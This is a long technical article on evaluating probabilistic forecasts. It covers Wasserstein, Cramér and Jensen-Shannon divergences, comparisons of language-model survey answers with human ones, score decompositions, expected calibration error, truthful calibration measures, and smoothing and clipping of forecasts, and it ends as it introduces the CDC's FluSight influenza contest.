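The area validation metric is better known as the *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, and is the first and most common of a family of Wasserstein distances. It is the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike KL, it accounts for how far apart two outcomes are, so if the temperature turns out to be 14 degrees, a forecast of exactly 15 scores better than one of exactly 25.

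Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, study training a model to minimize the Wasserstein distance from small samples. For a yes/no event, this distance is |p − q̂|, where p is the forecast and q̂ is the observed frequency, so the forecast with the lowest expected distance is the median of q̂. If the true probability is 60%, the best forecast is 100% with one observation per sample and 67% with six. If the true probability is 90%, it is 100% with samples of five. In general, with samples of size k, the best forecast is 100% for any event whose probability exceeds the k-th root of one half, which is 93% for samples of 10 and 97.7% for samples of 30.

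Larger samples help, but more samples of the same size don't, because each one pulls the model towards the same wrong answer. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pair of distributions and under mild conditions, the direction of improvement computed from a sample converges to the correct one as the sample grows. They also prove that for every sample size there are some distributions for which that direction is still badly wrong.

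Their replacement is the *Cramér distance*, the integral of the squared gap between cumulative curves. It is the score divergence of the CRPS, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call it the integrated quadratic distance. For numerical outcomes it is half the *energy distance*, which also applies to outcomes with several coordinates. Like the Wasserstein distance, it penalizes near misses less than distant ones, but it is k-proper for every k. Bellemare and colleagues show that if the square is replaced by another power of the gap, samples no longer give the correct direction on average.

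One experiment trained networks to predict a song's year, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numerical features. The network trained on the Cramér distance had the lowest typical error and a lower Wasserstein loss on new songs than the network trained on the Wasserstein loss. Its logarithmic score was slightly worse than that of a network trained on KL. In another experiment, networks filled in the missing half of a photographed face. The Wasserstein version produced nearly the same completion each time, while the Cramér version varied the hair, accessories and background. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that the sampling bias explains the lack of variety, but they did not isolate it from the other differences between the two methods. They call the Cramér distance strictly superior for machine learning. The mathematical case for it is strong when training uses small samples, but that is no reason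 to avoid the Wasserstein distance when both distributions are known.

### Ranking fifteen climate models

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used the Cramér distance to rank fifteen climate models by their simulations of the hottest day of the year in Europe. They divided the region into 154 grid boxes, compared each model's 30 yearly maxima for 1961 to 1990 with those in a re-analysis for each box, and averaged the distances over the boxes. They repeated the comparison with a second re-analysis from another institution, and with a simpler divergence that compares only the means.

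The two divergences gave similar rankings. Three models, from Germany, the United States and Japan, were about as close to the re-analyses as the re-analyses were to each other. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues consider this the best result one could reasonably hope for, since both re-analyses are attempts to reconstruct the same weather.

The choice of divergence matters here because k is only 30 in each box. The area metric could have given an advantage to a model with too little variation from year to year. The Cramér distance is also practical because it is in degrees, like the CRPS, and responds to every feature of the distribution. However, it is computed separately at each location, so it can't detect a model that gets every local distribution right but puts heatwaves in the wrong combinations of places.

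### What pooling hides

The proof of k-propriety assumes a single forecast for all k outcomes. If the forecast changes from case to case, comparing the average forecast with the pooled frequencies ignores which forecast went with which outcome.

Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. Three forecasters each give an average chance of 50%, and over a long record it rains on 50% of days.

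| Forecaster | Divergence of average forecast from pooled frequency | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct chance each day | 0 | 0.16 |
| Says 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swaps the two, saying 20% on the 80% days and 80% on the 20% days | 0 | 0.52 |

The third forecaster is worse than useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but no divergence between the pooled distributions can show it. Using a proper divergence doesn't help, because the average forecasts are identical. (Scores computed day by day can also rank forecasters in unexpected ways; see "Can a proper score prefer a badly calibrated forecast?".)

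Pooling does less harm in the climate comparison. A climate simulation of 1975 isn't meant to reproduce the weather of 1975, so pooling all 30 years doesn't discard any forecast for a particular year. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues still kept the locations separate, because pooling them would make a model that swapped the climates of Spain and Finland look perfect.

Researchers increasingly ask language models to answer questionnaires as if they were members of the public, then check the answers against real surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that output a full distribution of answers to questions from the US General Social Survey came within a JSD of 0.011 to 0.023 of the human distribution. On individual people's answers, however, the models' Brier and logarithmic scores at best tied with a simple statistical baseline and were usually worse. The models could reproduce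 the public's overall answers, but they added little or nothing about which people gave which answers. That may be enough for estimating national opinion, but a study that uses simulated people to find out how groups differ needs the individual scores as well.

### Language models and human answers

JSD comparisons of this kind have become common, and the number of human answers behind each one varies widely. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, each labeled by three to five people with one or more of 28 emotion categories. They asked four language models for 40 responses per comment and computed the JSD, in base 2, for each comment. The averages ran from 0.453 for Qwen3-8B to 0.587 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A smaller network trained on the same collection of labeled comments scored 0.299.

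With so few annotators, much of a JSD like this can be noise. If people's reactions to a comment were evenly spread over six emotions and four annotators chose one each, a model that predicted the exact true distribution would have an expected JSD of 0.31. With three equally common emotions, it would be 0.14. Inoshita and colleagues found that JSD rose steadily as annotators disagreed more, which sampling noise alone would also produce. They used the trained network for comparison rather than a second group of annotators, so the results don't show how low a score was achievable.

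The bias towards overconfidence is a smaller problem for this study. For a yes/no question with three answers, the best exaggeration of a 90% belief lowers the expected JSD by about 0.007 in base 2. That is too small to explain the gap between 0.453 and 0.299, but larger than the 0.003 gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, collected seven human decisions on each of 1,200 workplace dilemmas in which an employee could comply with a company rule, deviate from it or refer the matter to a superior. They scored models by 1 minus the JSD between the model's decisions and the human ones, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on advertising dilemmas with no added pressure, and 0.68 on finance dilemmas in which a superior or colleague encouraged breaking the rule. A score of 0.99 is only possible if the decisions are pooled across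 dilemmas, since seven people who disagree can't have the same split as five runs of a model. With about 280 human decisions in each pooled group, the bias of JSD is around a tenth of a percentage point.

Pooling brings back the other problem, because a model can nearly match the pooled rate while misrepresenting individual dilemmas. In the dilemmas without pressure, people complied 71.8% of the time. A model that always complied in seven dilemmas out of ten and never in the other three would come close to that figure. Yet people disagreed within almost every dilemma. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.11, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

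Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used a stronger design. They wrote 210 everyday inferences, such as whether a drought led to crops dying, and had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. Eight language models rated each inference 30 times. Thirty new people rated a sample of 30 inferences, to show how far apart two groups of humans would be. By Wasserstein distance, the models were much further from the original group than the new people were. Combining all the models narrowed the gap but did not close it. The Wasserstein distance is improper and favors forecasts that vary too little. The models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's, so this bias probably made the models look closer to people than they were, and the conclusion that they differ stands.

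A human baseline changes how a score should be interpreted, whatever the measure. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, tested how accurately language models sorted statements by the kind of solidarity they expressed towards migrants. The strongest models matched the human labels about as well as one annotator matched the others. The annotators' agreement with one another was limited, so a modest score on this task needn't mean a poor model.

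The baseline isn't a lower limit, however. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) compares two random resamples of real respondents and warns against treating the result as a universal bound. The squared distance for a yes/no question shows why. If k people answer and a model answers n times, the expected squared distance between the two observed frequencies is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/k + p(1 − p)/n.

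The expected distance between two groups of k people is 2q(1 − q)/k. A perfect model would have the same expected distance from one such group if it were sampled k times, and half that distance if it stated its probabilities exactly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) computes its human floor from two separate samples of equal size, using the energy distance, which is k-proper.

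The last term in the formula also penalizes models for varying their answers. If 90% of people say yes, the first and third terms add up to 0.018 for a perfect model asked five times, but only 0.010 for a model that always says yes. The second term is the same for both. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the share of the model's answers that were yes, removes the penalty on average.

### When a divergence is sound

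If the target distribution is known, every divergence that is zero only for identical distributions ranks the true forecast first. JSD, total variation and the Wasserstein distance are then all safe to use, although they may rank imperfect forecasts differently.

Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies by a divergence such as JSD is nearly safe when the sample is large. With 100 answers to a yes/no question whose true probability is 90%, the forecast with the best expected JSD is about 90.2%, an error too small to matter unless the forecasts being ranked are nearly tied. With three or five answers per question, it is safer to use a score divergence or the mean of a proper score over the individual answers.

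Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that their objections to improper divergences may not apply when the aim is to test whether two distributions are equal. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, checks whether the gap between one forecast and the data is larger than chance would produce if the forecast were right, allowing for sample size. It doesn't rank two forecasts by how close they are to the data. With a small sample, the test can miss a real difference, so passing it is only weak evidence that the distributions are equal. Kamath and colleagues used the two-sample version to compare their original raters with the new ones, and found no statistically significant difference.

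## Can a proper score prefer a badly calibrated forecast?

A proper score can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a well-calibrated one if the badly calibrated forecaster knows more. In the earlier example, rain has an 80% chance on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of day apart and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, with a mean Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster can tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 90% and 10%. Rain follows only 80% of the 90% forecasts, so they are overconfident, yet the second forecaster's mean Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

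A forecaster who states the true 80% and 20% scores 0.16, and no one with the same information can expect to do better under a proper score. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gives no such guarantee. The expected JSD from each day's outcome is 0.216 for the constant 50%, 0.144 for the true probabilities and 0.134 for the exaggerated forecasts, because JSD penalizes confident misses too lightly ("Why can Jensen-Shannon divergence reward overconfident forecasts?"). Both measures reasonably rank the exaggerated forecasts ahead of the constant 50%, but only JSD also ranks them ahead of the true probabilities.

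### Splitting a mean score into three parts

The mean of any proper score over many forecasts splits exactly as follows:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the Brier score, we group the days by forecast and find how often it rained in each group. *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the forecast and its group's rain frequency. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between the group frequencies and the overall frequency. *Uncertainty* is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency, so it is the same for every forecaster.

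| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the true 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Says 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 20% on the 80% days and 80% on the 20% days | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The exaggerating forecaster loses 0.01 through miscalibration and gains 0.09 through discrimination. The last forecaster in the table sorts the days just as well, and its entire penalty comes from assigning them the wrong probabilities.

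Allan Murphy published this three-part split for the Brier score in 1973, and meteorologists usually call the first two parts *reliability* and *resolution*. DeGroot and Fienberg extended a similar split to every proper score for yes/no events. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to any finite list of outcomes.

The derivation needs only the score divergence d and the entropy H. Take all the days with forecast p, and let c be the frequency of rain on them. Their mean score is

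S(p, c) = H(c) + d(p, c).

Averaging over all the forecasts gives the mean of H(c) plus the mean of d(p, c), which is the miscalibration. Now let m be the overall frequency of rain. Someone who always announced m would score S(m, c) = H(c) + d(m, c) on the same days. S is linear in its second argument and the values of c average to m, so the mean of S(m, c) is H(m). The mean of H(c) is therefore H(m) minus the mean of d(m, c), and

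mean score = mean of d(p, c) − mean of d(m, c) + H(m).

Under the logarithmic score, the 90% and 10% forecasts give 0.044 − 0.193 + 0.693 = 0.545. Forecasting the true probabilities scores 0.500 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693, so the order is the same as under the Brier score.

### Why correcting a forecast can't make it worse

Replacing a forecast with the observed frequency of the event after that forecast never worsens the expected score under a proper scoring rule. If it rains on a fraction c of the days with forecast p, replacing p with c changes the expected score on those days from S(p, c) to S(c, c), which is at least as good because S is proper. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a forecaster whose 70% forecasts precede rain only 40% of the time. Changing each of those forecasts to 40% lowers the average Brier score on those days by 0.3², or 0.09.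 In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), they add that the same correction is best under every proper score.

An improper measure can give a model a worse score after recalibration. Changing forecasts of 90% and 10% to the true probabilities of 80% and 20% raises the expected Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from 0.134 to 0.144. An analyst who recalibrated a model and checked the result by JSD could conclude that the recalibration had failed.

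Bröcker also defines what it means for one forecaster to know more than another. A forecaster is *sufficient* for a rival if they could apply some rule to their own forecasts, using random draws if necessary, and produce forecasts with the same statistical relation to the weather as the rival's. The 90% and 10% forecaster can imitate the constant forecaster by ignoring the difference between the days, but the constant forecaster can't imitate the first. A sufficient forecaster has at least as much discrimination as the rival under every strictly proper score. If both are calibrated, the better informed one therefore never has the worse expected score. If the better informed one is miscalibrated, a large enough calibration error can outweigh the extra information. In the rain example, the Brier score favors the better informed forecaster as long as the stated chances miss the true ones by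 less than 30 percentage points.

### Financial forecasts that fail a calibration test

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, found this conflict in forecasts for a stock-index future between 2008 and 2022. Each day, two models forecast the variance of the next day's return. HAR uses price movements within the day, and GARCH is a standard baseline. Dimitriadis and Puke scored both with a measure that suits variance forecasts and ran a common calibration test, which regresses the outcomes on the forecasts.

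| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean score | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 | 1.775 | fails (p = 0.001) |
| GARCH | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 | 2.522 | passes (p = 0.991) |

The model that fails the test has a significantly better score because, in the decomposition, its calibration error is real but far smaller than its advantage in distinguishing calm days from turbulent ones.

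The same thing happened with forecasts of the daily loss that should be exceeded only 1% of the time, which banks use to measure risk. The only method to pass the calibration test took the 1% quantile of the past 250 trading days. It had by far the worst score, 5.114 against 4.018 for HAR. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could label the best forecasts invalid and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

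Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue from such cases in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that developers should use calibration measures only to diagnose a system they can still fix, and should judge its quality by a proper score. This is sound advice for comparing systems, but a calibration error can still hurt a particular user. Suppose getting wet costs 1 and carrying an umbrella costs 0.85, so the umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of rain is above 85%. The exaggerated 90% forecast leads this person to carry it on days when the chance of rain is really 80%, at a cost of 0.85 instead of an expected 0.80, while the constant 50% forecast never leads them to the wrong choice. For someone whose umbrella costs 0.6, the exaggerated forecasts lower the average cost to 0.4, from 0.5 with the constant forecast. The Brier score averages over users with many different costs, and other proper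 scores weight those users differently (see "Which proper score should one use when they disagree?").

### Expected calibration error

Many machine learning papers judge probabilities mainly by *expected calibration error* (ECE). ECE groups the cases by forecast, takes the absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It isn't a scoring rule in the usual sense, because it can't grade a single forecast against its outcome. It also can't replace one, because it can rank a less useful forecaster higher. With unlimited data, the constant 50% forecast has an ECE of 0, the best possible value, and so do the true probabilities. The exaggerating forecaster has an ECE of 0.1, even though it is far more useful to most people than the constant one.

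With limited data, the constant 50% forecast can even have a lower ECE on average than the truthful forecast. Suppose the record covers 100 independent days, each equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of rain. The truthful forecaster's days fall into two groups of about 50, whose rain frequencies differ from 80% and 20% by chance. The constant forecaster's days form one group of 100, whose rain frequency tends to be closer to its forecast because the group is larger. The expected ECE is about 0.045 for the truthful forecast and 0.040 for the constant one.

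Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe a case in which a truthful forecaster's ECE stays high however many people are included. If each person's true risk is a different number between 1/3 and 2/3, a truthful forecaster never gives the same forecast twice. Every group then contains one person, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% for everyone has an expected ECE of about 0.004 with 10,000 people. Hartline and colleagues prove that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

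In practice, analysts avoid groups of one by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but the result then depends on the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots rain frequency against forecast probability for 86 days at Niamey in Niger, and the plot looks very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of an image classifier by the usual binned calibration error. The relation between that error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000.

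### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose choosing the bins by *isotonic regression*, which assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. The method sorts the cases by forecast and uses each case's outcome as its initial estimate. Whenever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and uses the average outcome of the merged group as the new estimate. It repeats this until the estimates no longer fall anywhere.

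For example, suppose five days had forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and it rained on the second, fourth and fifth. With rain coded as 1, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. They decrease only from the second day to the third, so the correction gives both days their average, 50%, and the corrected forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The mean Brier score is 0.166 for the original forecasts, 0.1 for the corrected ones, and 0.24 for a constant forecast of 60%, the overall frequency of rain. Miscalibration is the original score minus the corrected score, 0.066, and discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected score, 0.14. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the constant forecast's score, 0.066 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.166.

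The method doesn't require choosing bins and works with any proper score. It never gives a negative value for miscalibration or discrimination, as some other methods can. If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, its results for the Brier score equal Murphy's.

At Niamey, the uncertainty was 0.244 and the method gave the following results.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean Brier score |
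|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre ensemble (52 model runs) | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The raw ensemble, from a world-leading weather centre, separated wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies did, but it was so miscalibrated that it scored worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast of the overall frequency would have received. The record is short and covers one city in one rainy season, so it is weak evidence of how the ensemble performs elsewhere.

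Isotonic regression overfits small samples, which makes both miscalibration and discrimination look too large. In the five-day example, it assigns 100% to a day with a 60% forecast because of a single rainy outcome. Dimitriadis and Puke use a straight-line correction instead, partly for this reason and partly because it lets them test whether two forecasters' components differ significantly. Isotonic regression also assumes that the event is at least as likely when the forecast is higher. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that when this assumption fails, part of the calibration error shows up as lost discrimination. For the forecaster who says 20% on the 80% days, the best non-decreasing correction is a constant 50%, so the method reports a miscalibration of 0.27 and no discrimination, instead of 0.36 and 0.09.

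### When recalibration throws information away

The guarantee about corrected forecasts applies if each distinct forecast gets its own correction. *Histogram binning*, a common way to recalibrate classifiers, gives every forecast in a bin the same corrected value, which erases the differences between them. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) reexamined a 2022 study in which one version of this method reduced a type of ECE the most. The tests used seven image classifiers on two sets of photographs, with 10 and 100 categories.

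| Photographs | Version | Miscalibration (× 100) | Brier score (× 100) | Correct top guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | original | 0.063 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| 10 categories | histogram binning | 0.009 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| 100 categories | original | 0.039 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| 100 categories | histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.865 | 48.3% |

The method cut miscalibration by more than 85% in both cases but more than doubled the Brier score. Anyone who looked only at calibration would have chosen it. Isotonic regression did much better. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which interpolates between the merged groups so that different forecasts stay distinct, lowered the Brier score slightly below the original in both cases and preserved discrimination.

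### Calibration measures that don't reward misreporting

Forecasters can also manipulate a calibration measure by choosing a forecast to cancel an earlier error. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. In every block of three days, the first has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and usually has some calibration error because it rarely rains on exactly half of the first days. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, they say 50% again on the dry second day. If it doesn't, they say 50% again on the wet third day. They forecast the remaining day honestly. Exactly half of the 50% forecasts are then for rainy days, so the ECE is 0, but the mean Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

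Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure *truthful* if honest forecasts minimize its expected value, at least approximately. A calibration measure should also approach 0 for a calibrated forecaster and stay above 0 for a miscalibrated one. Proper scores are truthful but don't measure calibration, since an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.25 however long the record is. Haghtalab and colleagues compute an existing calibration measure on a random subset of the days. Forecasters then don't know which past errors will count, so they can't reliably cancel them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable one.

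Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for cases in which all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes. It splits the forecasts into two bins, those below a threshold and the rest. It sums the errors (forecast minus outcome) in each bin, squares each sum, adds the two squares, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The measure is the average of this result over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

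The division is what makes the measure truthful. The ordinary squared calibration error divides each bin's squared total by the size of that bin. Every bin then adds about the same amount of sampling noise, and forecasters can reduce the noise by using fewer different values. Hartline and colleagues' measure divides every bin by the same number, so with independent outcomes the noise adds up to the same amount however the forecasts fall into bins. What remains is the forecasts' own error, which is zero for the truth. In the 100-day rain example, the expected results are:

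| Forecaster | ECE | Hartline and colleagues' measure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the true 80% and 20% | 0.045 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |
| Always says 50% | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% and 10% | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.17 |

The new measure ranks the true probabilities first, but it still ranks the constant forecast above the exaggerated ones. It removes the incentive to misreport, but because it measures calibration, it gives little credit for information. Lu and colleagues extended the approach to several categories, and their truthful calibration errors showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

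If outcomes arrive between forecasts, as in weather forecasting, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be exactly truthful. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for independent outcomes. Suppose ten days with a 50% chance of rain precede ten days of certain rain, and the first ten all turn out dry. An honest forecaster looks miscalibrated, while one who keeps saying 50% through the rainy days sees rain after exactly half of the forecasts. This chance to gain by lying arises only if all of the first ten days are dry, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The paper also constructs measures under which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the record. These subtract an allowance for sampling noise from an existing measure and add a small multiple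 of the Brier score.

Measures based on the decisions people make with forecasts have a related problem. One such measure, *U-calibration*, gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025).

### Improving forecasts as the outcomes arrive

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that an algorithm that knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Hart treat expertise as the ability to group similar days together, and ask whether forecasts can be calibrated without losing that grouping. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on the days it was issued would achieve this, but those frequencies are known only afterward.

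Their solution, *calibeating*, replaces each day's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, the new forecasts beat the originals by at least the originals' miscalibration, even if the weather follows no stable pattern.

The correction takes time to help. For the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, it eventually improves the score by 0.01 a day. But the average of k earlier days is a noisy estimate of the true chance, and this noise worsens the expected score on the next such day by 0.16/k. Because these losses add up, the corrected forecasts overtake the originals in total score only after about 80 days of each kind. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of days for the Brier and logarithmic scores, and that no method can improve on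 this rate.

The logarithmic score requires a modified procedure. If the first day with a given forecast is dry, the running-average method gives 0% the next time that forecast appears, and the penalty is infinite if it then rains. Foster and Hart also found that calibeating under one proper score doesn't guarantee calibeating under another. In *Proper Calibeating*, they construct a ten-day example in which one perfectly calibrated series of forecasts calibeats another under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. However, if a series' miscalibration approaches 0 under the Brier score, it also approaches 0 under every bounded proper score. The running-average method calibeats under every proper score whose penalties never change too steeply with the forecast. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) covers further scores by treating calibeating as a standard problem in online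 learning, where an algorithm updates its choices after each outcome.

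## What does smoothing the probabilities do to a score?

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. One such miss makes the mean score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. The Brier and spherical scores stay finite at zero, as does Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has other faults ("Why can Jensen-Shannon divergence reward overconfident forecasts?"). Analysts who want to keep the logarithmic score usually replace the zero with a small positive number.

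The number that replaces a zero can decide which forecaster scores better. In a record of 100 daily forecasts where one event happened after a forecast of 0%, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a penalty of 6.9 for that day and adds 0.069 to the mean. Replacing it with 0.000001 adds 0.138. Suppose the forecaster averages 0.45 on the other 99 days, and a rival who never says 0% averages 0.53 over all 100. The first forecaster beats the rival with a mean of 0.515 if the replacement is 0.001, but loses with a mean of 0.584 if it is 0.000001.

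The logarithmic score is proper despite its infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens, because someone who sincerely believes the event is impossible expects no penalty for saying 0%. In practice, though, many zeros come from rounding 0.3% down, or from counting how often something happened in a sample too small to contain it, rather than from sincere belief. Forecasters can fix such zeros before scoring. If the evaluator fixes them afterwards, forecasters who know the rule may expect a better score by reporting something other than their belief.

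### Mixing the forecast or smoothing the outcome

One repair mixes every forecast with a uniform one. With 10% mixing, the evaluator replaces a yes/no forecast p by 0.9p + 0.05 and then applies a strictly proper score. The expected score is lowest when the *mixed* forecast equals the true chance q, so the best report is

p = (q − 0.05)/0.9.

A forecaster who believes 90% gets the best expected score by announcing 94.4%, and one who believes 95% or more does best by announcing 100%. If the first forecaster honestly announces 90%, the evaluator smooths it to 86%, and the expected penalty under the logarithmic score is 0.332, compared with 0.325 for announcing 94.4%.

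Mixing is the right correction when a known share of the records is wrong, as in the section on Jensen-Shannon divergence. An evaluator who mixes by 10% in effect assumes that one record in twenty is wrong.

*Label smoothing* softens the outcome and leaves the forecast unchanged. With 10% smoothing, a rainy day counts as 95% rain and 5% dry, so a forecast of p for rain gets a logarithmic penalty of −0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p). If the probability of rain is q, the smoothed outcome averages 0.9q + 0.05, which is also the best forecast to report. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 90% should therefore report 86%. A forecast of 0% or 100% now gets an infinite penalty whatever happens, rather than only when it is wrong.

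Developers use label smoothing when training classifiers to discourage a network from pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. For yes/no labels, 10% smoothing has the same expected loss as flipping 5% of the labels at random. With ten categories and the same smoothing, a network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would give 91% to the correct category of an image whose category is certain. A user can undo this by subtracting 0.01 from each probability and dividing by 0.9, but only if the network has learned the smoothed frequencies.

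The two distortions cancel if the evaluator mixes the forecast and smooths the outcome by the same amount. The score then compares 0.9p + 0.05 with 0.9q + 0.05, which are equal only when p = q, so it is strictly proper. No penalty is infinite. Under the logarithmic version, the penalty for a 100% forecast is 0.20 if it comes true and 2.85 if it doesn't. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of observed frequencies from a forecast also stays proper, for any number of outcomes, if an analyst adds the same small constant to both lists of probabilities and rescales them. Adding the constant to the forecast alone gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

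### Clipping the forecast or capping the penalty

*Clipping* moves any forecast outside a permitted range to the nearest end of it. Suppose the range for a yes/no event is 1% to 99%. Under a strictly proper score, the expected penalty falls as the forecast rises toward the true chance, then increases beyond it. Someone who believes the chance is 99.9% therefore expects the lowest permitted penalty at 99%, which is where clipping moves their honest report. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because reports of 99%, 99.9% and 100% all get the same penalty. Clipping at 1% is harmless for rain forecasts, but for rare disasters it gives forecasts of one in 200 and one in a million the same score.

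With several categories, raising the small probabilities to a minimum pushes the total above 100%, and the usual remedy is to divide every probability by the new total. This can make a proper score improper. Suppose there are ten categories and a minimum of 5%, and a forecaster believes the first category has a 60% chance and the other nine 4.4% each. If the forecaster reports these beliefs, the minimum raises the total to 105%, and rescaling cuts the first category to 57.1%. If the forecaster instead reports 67.5% for the first category and splits the rest evenly, the total is 112.5%, and rescaling gives exactly 60% and 4.4%. The best report therefore overstates the first category by 7.5 percentage points.

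Rescaling differently avoids the problem for the logarithmic score. The evaluator sets the small categories to the minimum and scales down only the others, repeating the step if another category falls below the minimum. Among permitted forecasts, the result has the best expected score for someone who believes the original forecast, so forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. In the example, the honest and exaggerated reports both end up with 55% on the first category, and they tie.

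Evaluators can also cap the penalty without changing the forecast. Sources that treat higher scores as better call this a floor. Suppose the logarithmic penalty is capped at −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and the true chance of an event is 0.1%. Reporting 0.1% gives an expected penalty of 0.0056, while reporting 0% gives 0.0046. Both reports get the maximum penalty if the event happens, but a 0% report gets no penalty if it doesn't. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 2.7% therefore does best by reporting zero. Clipping at 1% would instead treat a 0% report as 1% whether or not the event happened, so clipping a yes/no forecast doesn't reward misreporting the way capping the penalty does.

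The table gives the best reports under the logarithmic score, with 10% for mixing and smoothing, a clipping range of 1% to 99%, and a cap of 4.6.

| What the evaluator changes | Best report if the true chance is 90% | Best report if the true chance is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes the forecast | 94.4% | 100% |
| Smooths the outcome | 86% | 94.9% |
| Mixes and smooths equally | 90% | 99.9% |
| Clips the forecast | 90% | anything from 99% to 100% |
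| Caps the penalty | 90% | 100% |

### The dispute over the influenza forecasts

Since the 2013/14 season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, a contest in which outside teams forecast influenza. Its original targets were based on the share of outpatient visits for flu-like symptoms: its value one to four weeks ahead, the week the season starts, the peak week and the height of the peak. Teams spread their probability over bins, such as single weeks or steps of 0.1 percentage points.

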